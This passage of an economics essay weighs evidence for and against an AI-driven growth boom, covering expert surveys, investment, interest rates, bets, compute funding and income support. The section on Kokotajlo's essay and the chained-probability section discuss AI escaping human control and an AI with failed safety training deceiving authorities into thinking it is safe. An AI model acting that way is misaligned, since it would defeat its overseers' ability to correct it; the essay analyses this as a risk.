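AI's effect on output is also little larger than a routine revision to GDP. On their starting estimates, AI had raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026, after more than three years. In November, the revision to a single quarter's GDP changed the level of output by about 0.2%.

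Large effects would be much easier to detect. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from its average by 1.5 points. Economists would need about nine years of data to be fairly confident of a one-point increase, but they could detect a three-point increase after one year. The OECD's estimates for TFP, all below one point a year, could therefore remain unconfirmed well into the 2030s. The 15% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be unmistakable within a few quarters of starting.

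Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a boom in 2029. It is stronger evidence against models in which the boom starts almost immediately, such as GATE, whose default settings produce 23% world economic growth in 2027.

The share of all work that people do with AI should show which scenario is unfolding earlier than GDP does. That share was 1.4% in mid-2026. To reach its projected level at the start of 2030, it would have to grow by an average of about 35% a year in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one. If growth were steady, the share would be 1.9%, 2.6% and 3.4%, respectively, by mid-2027.

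The nearest published figure is Allen's, which shows the share of firms using AI growing by 68% in the year to September 2025. That is between the modest and substantial rates, but the comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user whether it relies on AI for one task or for hundreds. The amount of AI-assisted work could therefore grow much faster than the number of firms using AI, or more slowly if the latest firms to adopt it use it least. A regular survey of how many hours people work with AI, and how much time it saves them, would be a better test.

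Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed tracking a range of public data to see when AI's effects spread beyond investment into jobs and aggregate productivity. In July they saw limited signs of this spread, even though financial markets had responded strongly to news about AI.

Early signs of a boom are most likely to appear in software, because programmers already have agents that can do long tasks. If the fast scenarios are right, growth in software releases and use should begin to catch up with growth in code. The finding of 20–30% more releases counts against a boom in the very near term, but it dates from May 2026, and agents appear to have improved a great deal since, judging by OpenAI's figures.

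## What forecasters, investors and bettors expect

Output data can't yet show whether the slow or the fast scenarios are more accurate, so the next best evidence is what informed people expect, especially those who lose money if they are wrong. Most economists expect ordinary growth. Technology companies are investing as if AI will become far more productive, and a few people have bet on a boom.

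### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

Karger and colleagues ran their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. They analyzed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

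The experts who finished are a small and possibly unusual group. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of especially well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match those invited, but weighting can't correct for any difference in outlook between economists who will spend a day on AI forecasts and those who won't.

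Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI at the end of 2030. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people, but AI did not have to be in wide use.

| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; literature reviews like a good PhD student's; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
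| Moderate | Almost all five-day freelance programming jobs; rapid advances in solar cells from automated labs; driving anywhere people can | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk; years of research in months or days; robots that help in any home or factory | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

The groups agree closely, and even the AI experts consider rapid progress unlikely. But these probabilities may already be out of date, because the survey ended before most of 2026's advances. Between March and October, for example, OpenAI's estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled.

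### Growth with and without rapid progress

The next table shows median forecasts of average yearly GDP growth. "Expected" forecasts take all of a respondent's views about AI into account, and "if rapid" forecasts assume the rapid scenario. The last column gives the median low and high estimates. Each respondent saw a 10% chance that growth would be below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above their high estimate.

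| Group | Expected, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2045–49 | Range if rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The earlier period ends at about the time the scenario's AI arrives, so it is a poor test of what rapid progress would do. By 2045–49 the economy would have had 15 years or more to adapt, yet the economists' median growth forecast rises only to 3.5%. Their forecasts imply that, with rapid progress, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect.

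The AI experts behind the 5.3% figure disagree widely. The middle half of their best guesses for growth under rapid AI progress runs from 3.1% to 10%, so about a quarter of them expect 10% or more. The middle half of economists' guesses runs from 3.0% to 4.5%.

According to Karger and colleagues, economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, aging populations, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could *reduce* growth by causing war, unrest or a catastrophe. Respondents who forecast the highest growth put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

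### What the economists disagree about

Each economist is uncertain about AI progress and its effect on growth, and economists disagree with each other about both. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, combined the distributions, and divided the total variance (a measure of how spread out the possible growth rates are) into four parts.

| Source of variance in GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
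|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for less than a fifth, and about 98% of that disagreement is about how AI will affect growth.

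The breakdown combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about AI. This probably matters little, because the economists' median growth forecasts for these scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart in 2025–29 and 0.8 in 2045–49.

A more serious limit is that the result depends on economists expecting rapid AI to add little to growth. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid AI between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only 0.14 points. If it led to 30% growth, the same move would change expected growth by 3.7 points. Karger and colleagues therefore show only what divides the economists they surveyed. Cunningham, who compared published forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's to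 Epoch AI's, could be right that the main dispute among those is about AI progress.

The economists' forecasts of AI use also suggest that they disagree with the fast scenarios mainly about economics. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects people to use generative AI for 24% of working hours in 2030, not far below the extreme Anthropic scenario, where people do 30% of all work with AI. Yet the economists expect growth of 3.3% a year over 2025–29, while growth in the Anthropic scenario would average 7–8%, assuming 2% growth until mid-2026.

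Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

### Did past growth anchor the forecasts?

The survey website prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn forecasts toward it. The clearest sign of this is the public's median forecast for 2025–29, which was 2.4%, the same as the recent average shown on the website, even though few people outside economics know how fast GDP has been growing.

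Anchoring is a less convincing explanation for the economists' answers. They saw past data for the other questions too, and often gave forecasts far from it. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of working hours that involve generative AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 62% in 2050. They also expect labor productivity growth to double to 4%, and the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%. Their GDP growth forecast is only 3.5% partly because fewer people would be working.

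The AI experts saw the same display, and it did not stop a quarter of them from forecasting growth of 10% or more.

A better test of anchoring would hide the past data from a random half of respondents. Without one, we can't tell how large the effect is. It may well explain some of the clustering around 2.5%, but it probably isn't the main reason economists expect growth of 3.5% rather than 30% after rapid AI progress. They gave specific economic reasons, and whether those reasons are right doesn't depend on whether they saw the past data.

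### Forecasts since the survey

In February 2026, the institute also put the scenario questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that regularly forecasts AI progress. Panel members gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. That would make sense if people think rapid AI progress adds only one or two percentage points to growth.

The institute also found that about 80% of each group it asked thought the world would change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (October 2026). That question was not about GDP, and an economy growing 5% a year could look much the same after four years.

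Official forecasts also remain close to 2%. The International Monetary Fund expects American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027 is 2.4%, while Musk thinks AI could raise growth to 4% that year. Gad Levanon, a labor economist, expects 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Even these higher forecasts are well within the range of American growth over the past 75 years.

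### A boom inferred from investment

Companies that spend heavily on AI presumably expect to earn the money back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending.

They start with capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. They put the total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. In their model, a company whose capital becomes *m* times as productive wants *m* times as much of it. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion a year would just maintain a stock of $620 billion. Investment over the four years must replace one year's wear on that stock, enlarge it *m*-fold, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

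2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*].

The solution is *m* = 2.7. Wachter and Wachter call a jump in productivity of this size a boom.

The AI sector started at about 3.1% of output, so making it 2.7 times as large adds only about 5% to GDP. The model then assumes a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Booms, including the first | Probability | GDP gain from AI | Gain per year over seven years | AI sector's share of output |
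|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 2 | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | 3 | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 39% |

The yearly gains in the table are compounded. Wachter and Wachter divide the total by seven instead, which gives 8.3 points a year in the last row. They date the gains to 2030, but the full effect of a boom that year would come later, after companies had built the extra data centers.

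The probability-weighted average gain is about 26%, close to the 32% in the extreme Anthropic scenario. But only the 5% in the first row comes from investment data. The rest depends on the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

Even the 5% depends on spending that had not happened yet. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was for 2026 and 2027, and no company had given official guidance for 2027. The 2027 estimate may turn out too low. Wachter and Wachter assumed that investment would rise by $335 billion that year, but by December the largest cloud companies planned to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

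A larger problem is that investment reflects what managers believe, and they can be wrong, as they were when telecommunications companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competition can also produce too much investment if several companies each build enough data centers to win the same customers. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. Each company's spending still implies a productivity gain, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, but the effect on GDP would be smaller if most of the companies failed.

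The managers are building for future customers, so the small effect on aggregate productivity that Carollo and colleagues found neither confirms nor refutes their expectations. The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey of late November 2026 expected growth to continue, and considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession.

The model also leaves out weak links. It adds the AI sector's output to the rest of the economy's at constant prices, so a sector that produces 20 times as much is worth almost 20 times as much. If AI services' share of income falls as they get cheaper, as it did for computers, the gains in the lower rows are too high. Wachter and Wachter cover this possibility only indirectly, through the chance that no further booms happen.

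### What interest rates can reveal

If investors widely expected a boom, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should already be high. By the formula *r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*, with *η* between 1 and 2, each extra point of expected growth adds one to two points to the real rate. Yet Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year American government bonds at only 2.7% in 2026, far less than investors would demand if they were sure of 18% growth.

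The yield is much weaker evidence against a *chance* of a boom. Suppose investors see a probability *p* that everyone will be so rich in 30 years that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out then is valuable only if the boom doesn't happen, so they will pay 1 − *p* times its usual price. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yield by

−ln(1 − *p*) / 30.

With *p* at 20%, the yield rises by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points at 50% and 7.7 points at 90%. A yield of 2.7% therefore rules out general confidence in an enormous boom, but investors could still be giving one a 20% chance.

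Uncertainty weakens the signal further, because people who are unsure what to expect also want safe savings, which holds down the safe interest rate. In Wachter and Wachter's main example, which assumes a 4% chance each year of another boom, the rate therefore rises by only about half a percentage point. With the 50% chance they assume for 2029 and 2030, their formula gives a rise of about 2.5 points, but two such years would add less than 0.2 points to the average rate over 30 years.

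Faster growth also makes public debt easier to repay, so investors worry less about default and accept a lower rate on government bonds. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase in American rates. A small rise caused by AI would therefore be hard to detect, especially because inflation fears and government borrowing also move long-term rates.

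### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 five people bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll organized the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. On the other side, Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000. (Moll's co-author Alex Imas is not a party to it.)

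The terms, published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), compare each quarter's GDP per person with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The amounts rise with inflation, and nobody has to set money aside in advance.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports different stakes at the same odds, $80,000 against $20,000, and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as participants. More people may have joined after August.

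The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. If the probability of fast growth is *p*, it breaks even when

*p* × 240,000 = (1 − *p*) × 60,000,

so *p* = 60,000 / 300,000 = 20%. It is tempting to conclude that the fast-growth side believes the chance is above 20% and the other side believes it is below.

But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both worlds. In a boom, people may already be rich, or machines may have made most goods cheap. If a dollar is worth only *w* times as much to someone in the fast-growth world as in the slow one, that person breaks even at

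*p* = 1 / (1 + 4*w*).

| Value of a dollar after fast growth, relative to slow growth | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If everyone were twice as rich after a boom and a dollar were worth half as much to them, betting on fast growth would appeal only to people who put its chance above a third. A skeptic such as Moll could put the chance at 30% and still expect to benefit from betting against it, because he would lose money only in a boom, when he would need it less.

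The right value of *w* depends on how large a boom the bettor expects. A single year of 15% growth would settle the bet, and it would make people only about 13% richer than 2% growth would. In that case, the break-even probability is just 24%, even with *η* at 2. For MacAskill, *w* could also be above 1, because any winnings would go to charities working on AI safety and similar risks, and those charities might need money most during a boom.

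The bet is still useful because it has a clear threshold and a date, but the threshold is high. The 15.4% GDP growth in the extreme Anthropic scenario would be about 14.8% per person if the population grew by half a percent, which is just below the threshold. Growth of 10% a year until 2033 would nearly double the economy and prove Moll and Imas wrong, but Moll would still win the bet.

An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders sets an even higher threshold but allows more time. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, one way for Barnett to win is for yearly world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% before 2043. Someone who expects full automation in the late 2030s could take Moll's side of the 2033 bet and Barnett's side of this one without contradiction.

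## Which parts of a scenario depend on its growth rate

A bet on GDP can settle whether a boom came, but most events in a fast scenario don't require one. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and many office jobs, the United States and China arm against each other, and in one ending people lose control of AI. Someone who finds 30% growth absurd can still believe most of this.

| Claim | What it requires | Does it need fast GDP growth? |
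|---|---|---|
| Companies keep buying much more computing power | Rising AI revenue or patient investors | Probably not before 2029, but increasingly after that |
| AI automates AI research | Capable AI and enough computing power | Only through funding |
| Mass job loss | AI replaces workers faster than they find new jobs | No, but output per worker must grow fast |
| Military build-up | A government willing to pay | No |
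| A robot economy that doubles every year | Factories, materials and energy | Yes, once it is large |
| Political backlash | Layoffs, accidents or fear | No |
| Loss of human control | AI that can get around human oversight | No, although growth might still come first |

### Jobs, weapons and politics

If AI took over the work of 10% of American workers in three years and none of them found another job, the economy would produce about as much as before with 90% as many workers. Output per worker would be 11% higher, which would add 3.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. Labor productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so layoffs on this scale would stand out in the productivity figures even if GDP looked ordinary.

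Governments can also pay for weapons without an economic boom. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Doubling that would take another 3% of GDP, which a frightened government could borrow or take from other spending. Even the million robots a month in *AI 2027* would cost only $360 billion a year at $30,000 each. But if production doubled every year, it would reach 96 million robots a year after three years. At the same price, they would cost $2.9 trillion, almost 9% of American GDP, so a robot economy would soon show up in the statistics unless prices collapsed.

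Political backlash against AI can slow growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post on LessWrong, describes the view that governments will keep AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine. In that case, very strong AI could exist without making everybody rich.

### Faster research without a boom

An AI company could automate all its research with almost no direct effect on GDP. If AI replaced 10,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, the company would save $10 billion a year, or 0.03% of American GDP.

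A large acceleration of AI research may be close. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." The statement comes from the risk section of a share prospectus and rests on internal estimates, so it is weaker evidence than a published measurement. Anthropic made this statement when AI's effect on national productivity was too small to see clearly.

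AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics without a matching rise in economic growth. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed whether AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. Less than a year and a half later, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). American economic growth stayed within its usual range during that time.

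### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

More than four years before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Kokotajlo, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He focused on a "point of no return," when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI could both bring about this point and speed up growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

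To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Companies must also design products, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be too expensive for most of this work, but it could still direct a political faction. It might not even need to seize power. If its safety training had failed, it might only have to convince the authorities that the training had worked, and many respected people would already believe that.

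Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850.

A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that world population growth had doubled by 1700, so growth was already accelerating. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought that most of the argument still held. The example is suggestive at best, since it concerns rival human empires, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

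Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a stronger objection. In a later review posted with *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's reasoning is that AI could shorten product development so much that companies would deploy each system, and speed up the economy, before a substantially better one arrived.

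There are also many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over the world, so one might expect some extra growth before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that growth might not visibly accelerate until AI has automated something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also be able to do one of the few things that lead to a point of no return.

Evidence since 2020 partly supports both sides. Companies do put new AI models to work quickly, as Christiano expected, but AI can now do work that few people can, and GDP hasn't changed much as a result. The essay makes a good case that loss of control could come before or after GDP growth speeds up, so ordinary growth doesn't assure safety. It doesn't establish that loss of control would come first, though Kokotajlo thinks it probably would.

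Kokotajlo agreed with one critic that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than GDP. That indicator has moved a lot. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A valuation reflects what investors expect, so it can rise years before GDP does, or even if the expected boom never comes.

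### Who pays for the computing power

Growth affects the rest of a scenario most strongly through money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely in 2027.

The four companies have little spare cash for this. Their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Raising investment to $1 trillion would take about $260 billion more than in 2026. At least $200 billion of that would have to come from growing profits, borrowing or selling shares.

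Much of the money must eventually come from people who pay for AI. The two largest independent AI companies are growing quickly, but OpenAI loses more than it earns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $10.9–13.5 billion (reports differ) | $0.6 billion |
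| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | $68 billion (third quarter times four) |
| Growth in computing spending | 3-fold a year | 4-fold a year |

The data on OpenAI's revenue come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the data on its losses come from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) and Landymore's December article. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the growth in computing spending comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

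OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This is bad news for OpenAI but weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because the stall was reportedly due in part to a poorly received model, and customers can switch to Anthropic or Google.

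OpenAI also has time to recover. Forlini reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. If the rate doubled each year, the money would run out in early 2028, around when the AI Futures Project now expects AI to automate coding.

### How much revenue the spending needs

A rough calculation shows what customers would have to pay. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on AI infrastructure into servers and networking equipment that last six years, and the rest into data centers that last 7 to 40 years. If investors want a 10% return, a server must earn about 23% of its price each year. A building that lasts 20 years must earn about 12%. Each dollar of investment therefore has to bring in

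0.65 × 0.23 + 0.35 × 0.12 ≈ 0.19

dollars a year after running costs. Customers must pay more than that, because AI companies also have staff, electricity and other bills. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion in third-quarter revenue on computing, and some of that covered electricity and the cloud providers' own staff. If half of AI revenue is left to pay for equipment and buildings, each dollar invested needs about 38 cents of revenue a year.

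The table applies this to the four companies' investment from 2026 to 2028. Its last column starts from the whole generative AI market, which You and Bye estimated at almost $200 billion a year in August 2026.

| Investment after 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 | Yearly AI revenue needed by August 2029 | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $740 billion | $0.74 trillion | $0.74 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 62% |
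| Rises to $1 trillion, then stays there | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 73% |
| Grows 70% a year | $1.3 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 99% |
| Doubles every year | $1.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 114% |

These figures are too high to the extent that the new data centers serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers, who already pay for them, but too low to the extent that AI revenue must also pay for older data centers and those of other companies.

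Investment has lately grown by 70% or more a year. For that to continue, AI revenue would have to double every year, which means growing 19% a quarter. Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than twice that fast in the third quarter, but OpenAI's then stopped growing. Even if investment stayed flat, revenue would have to keep rising by more than 60% a year, because companies have built so much ahead of demand.

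None of this requires an economic boom before 2029. Revenue of $1.6 trillion would be about 3% of what workers worldwide earn, so customers could pay for AI largely with the money they save on wages.

Sevilla and Edelman expected a closer connection between AI revenue and economic growth. They thought that AI companies could double their revenue every year until 2030, and that revenue of several hundred billion dollars would be enough to double the rate of economic growth. The second claim looks too strong, because adding two points to American growth takes about $600 billion of *additional* output every year, and some AI revenue only replaces wages.

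The connection does become closer after 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They can therefore quadruple their computing power every year for a few years by taking a larger share. Once they can't increase their share any further, continuing at that pace would require total investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year, it would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of American GDP on the no-AI path. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

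### If the money runs short

A shortage of money would slow the growth of computing capacity gradually, because companies have already signed contracts for years ahead, including $924 billion of future purchases by Alphabet. Data centers also take a long time to build, so companies expand in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes.

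If the four companies held investment at $740 billion a year and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, their total computing power would still quadruple by the end of 2029. If investment grew 70% a year instead, their computing power would increase 12-fold by then. With flat investment, they would reach that level only in 2033.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect computing power to AI progress. In their model, the length of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used to train it and on better algorithms, which in turn come from experiments that need computing power. If computing power has grown steadily, the model implies

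growth of task length = constant × growth of computing power.

Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of task length. Applying this to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, which slow down from about 2028, moves the date when AI can succeed at month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033. The date when it can succeed 80% of the time becomes seven years later, because more of the progress toward that milestone would happen after the slowdown begins.

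On the same assumption, flat investment from 2027 would delay a milestone from the end of 2028 to about autumn 2030. The end of 2028 is Kokotajlo's median date for automating all AI research. The delay would be shorter if leading labs took over computing power that other companies now use.

The model may also exaggerate the delay because it assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress, which rules out the self-sustaining software acceleration that many fast scenarios rely on. Its direct evidence is also thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly constant relationship with some leveling off at the top. The calculation is best read as an estimate of the delay a funding slowdown would cause if AI can't yet improve itself without more chips.

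### One doubtful step in a chain

The table breaks a fast scenario into four steps. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep funding more computing power through 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| AI automates nearly all AI research | 50% | 35% |
| AI outperforms people at most work | 60% | 21% |
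| The economy grows 30% a year | 20% | 4.2% |

If the chance of the last step is 5% instead of 20%, the chance of the whole scenario falls from about 4% to about 1%, but the chance that AI outperforms people at most work is still 21%.

The order of events in a story can also mislead readers. Suppose AI that outperforms people at most work has a 30% chance of escaping human control, whether or not the economy booms. The chance of losing control is then 0.21 × 0.30, or 6.3%. A reader who assumed the boom had to come first, because it does in the story, would multiply 4.2% by 30% and get only 1.3%.

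Funding is the exception. If AI could outperform people only with computing power paid for by an economic boom, growth would have to come first, and any reason to doubt the growth would also be a reason to doubt superhuman AI. This dependence matters most for scenarios in which the decisive advances come in the 2030s.

### What slow growth through 2028 would refute

Growth of about 2% a year through 2028 would refute the original dates in *AI 2027*, which describes growth in 2028 as "stratospheric". It would also rule out Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth averages about 8% a year between mid-2026 and the start of 2029. Anthropic's substantial scenario would be harder to reject, because its growth averages a little under 4% a year over the same period, and two and a half years is barely long enough to distinguish that from 2%.

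The lesson for the earlier steps depends on how confident someone was that growth would follow. Suppose the deadline for the whole chain above passes without a boom. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI nonetheless outperforms people at most work is

0.21 × 0.80 / (1 − 0.042) = 17.5%,

only slightly below the original 21%. For someone who had given growth a 90% chance of following, it would fall from 21% to 2.6%. Economists who never expected a boom would therefore learn little about AI from its absence, whereas believers in a quick boom should become much more doubtful about the technology.

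Slow growth through 2028 would not refute forecasts of automated AI research, since Kokotajlo's latest median forecast is the end of 2028. It would also be weak evidence about whether full automation will arrive in the 2040s, as it does in Korinek and Suh's main scenario.

AI revenue would be a better test by then, although it can grow fast for a while even if the economy grows slowly. If the whole AI market tripled every year from $200 billion, it would reach $1.8 trillion in August 2028, which could happen in an ordinary economy, and $16 trillion in August 2030, which would be very hard to reconcile with 2% economic growth. If revenue were still tripling every year at the end of 2028, the fast scenarios would be behind schedule but still possible. If it were growing 20–30% a year, like a mature technology company's, investors would have little reason to fund the computing power that the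 earlier steps need.

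## How policy conclusions change with the growth assumption

Governments have to set taxes, benefits and AI rules before they know how fast the economy will grow. Some of these decisions would change completely depending on whether growth is about 2.5%, 5% or 15% a year, while others would hardly change. These rates are close to those that the three Anthropic scenarios reach by 2030.

### Income support

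In the extreme scenario, people in office, professional and sales jobs earn 31% less as a group in 2030 than they would have without AI, counting those out of work as earning nothing. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would make up the loss. Even after the transfer, the rest of the economy would be more than 20% ahead.

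Their results allow the same calculation for the other scenarios. These workers hold 62% of jobs, and labor earns 60% of income, so at average pay they would earn about 37% of GDP without AI. In the extreme scenario they lose 31% of that, which equals 11.6% of GDP without AI, or 8.8% of the scenario's larger GDP.

| Scenario in 2030 | GDP gain from AI | Fall in these workers' total pay | Transfer that makes up for it, share of GDP | Share of the GDP gain it uses |
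|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, 2.4% growth | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Substantial, 5.4% growth | 8.3% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 21% |
| Extreme, 15.4% growth | 32.4% | 31% | 8.8% | 36% |
| Variant with weak investment and no new tasks | 7.2% | About 16% | 5.6% | 84% |

The last row comes from a variant in which AI is as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers nine times out of ten and creates no new tasks for them. Displaced workers also take longer to find other jobs, and investors add little capital. GDP rises almost as much as in the substantial scenario, but the transfer is 3.5 times as large. The people who gained from AI would have to give up nearly all of their gains.

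Growth is a poor guide to how much income support people will need. A government that expects 5% growth instead of 15% can't conclude that a small program will be enough.

The right kind of support also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if pay in office and professional jobs adjusted immediately, it would fall 42% below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would stay slightly above that level, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

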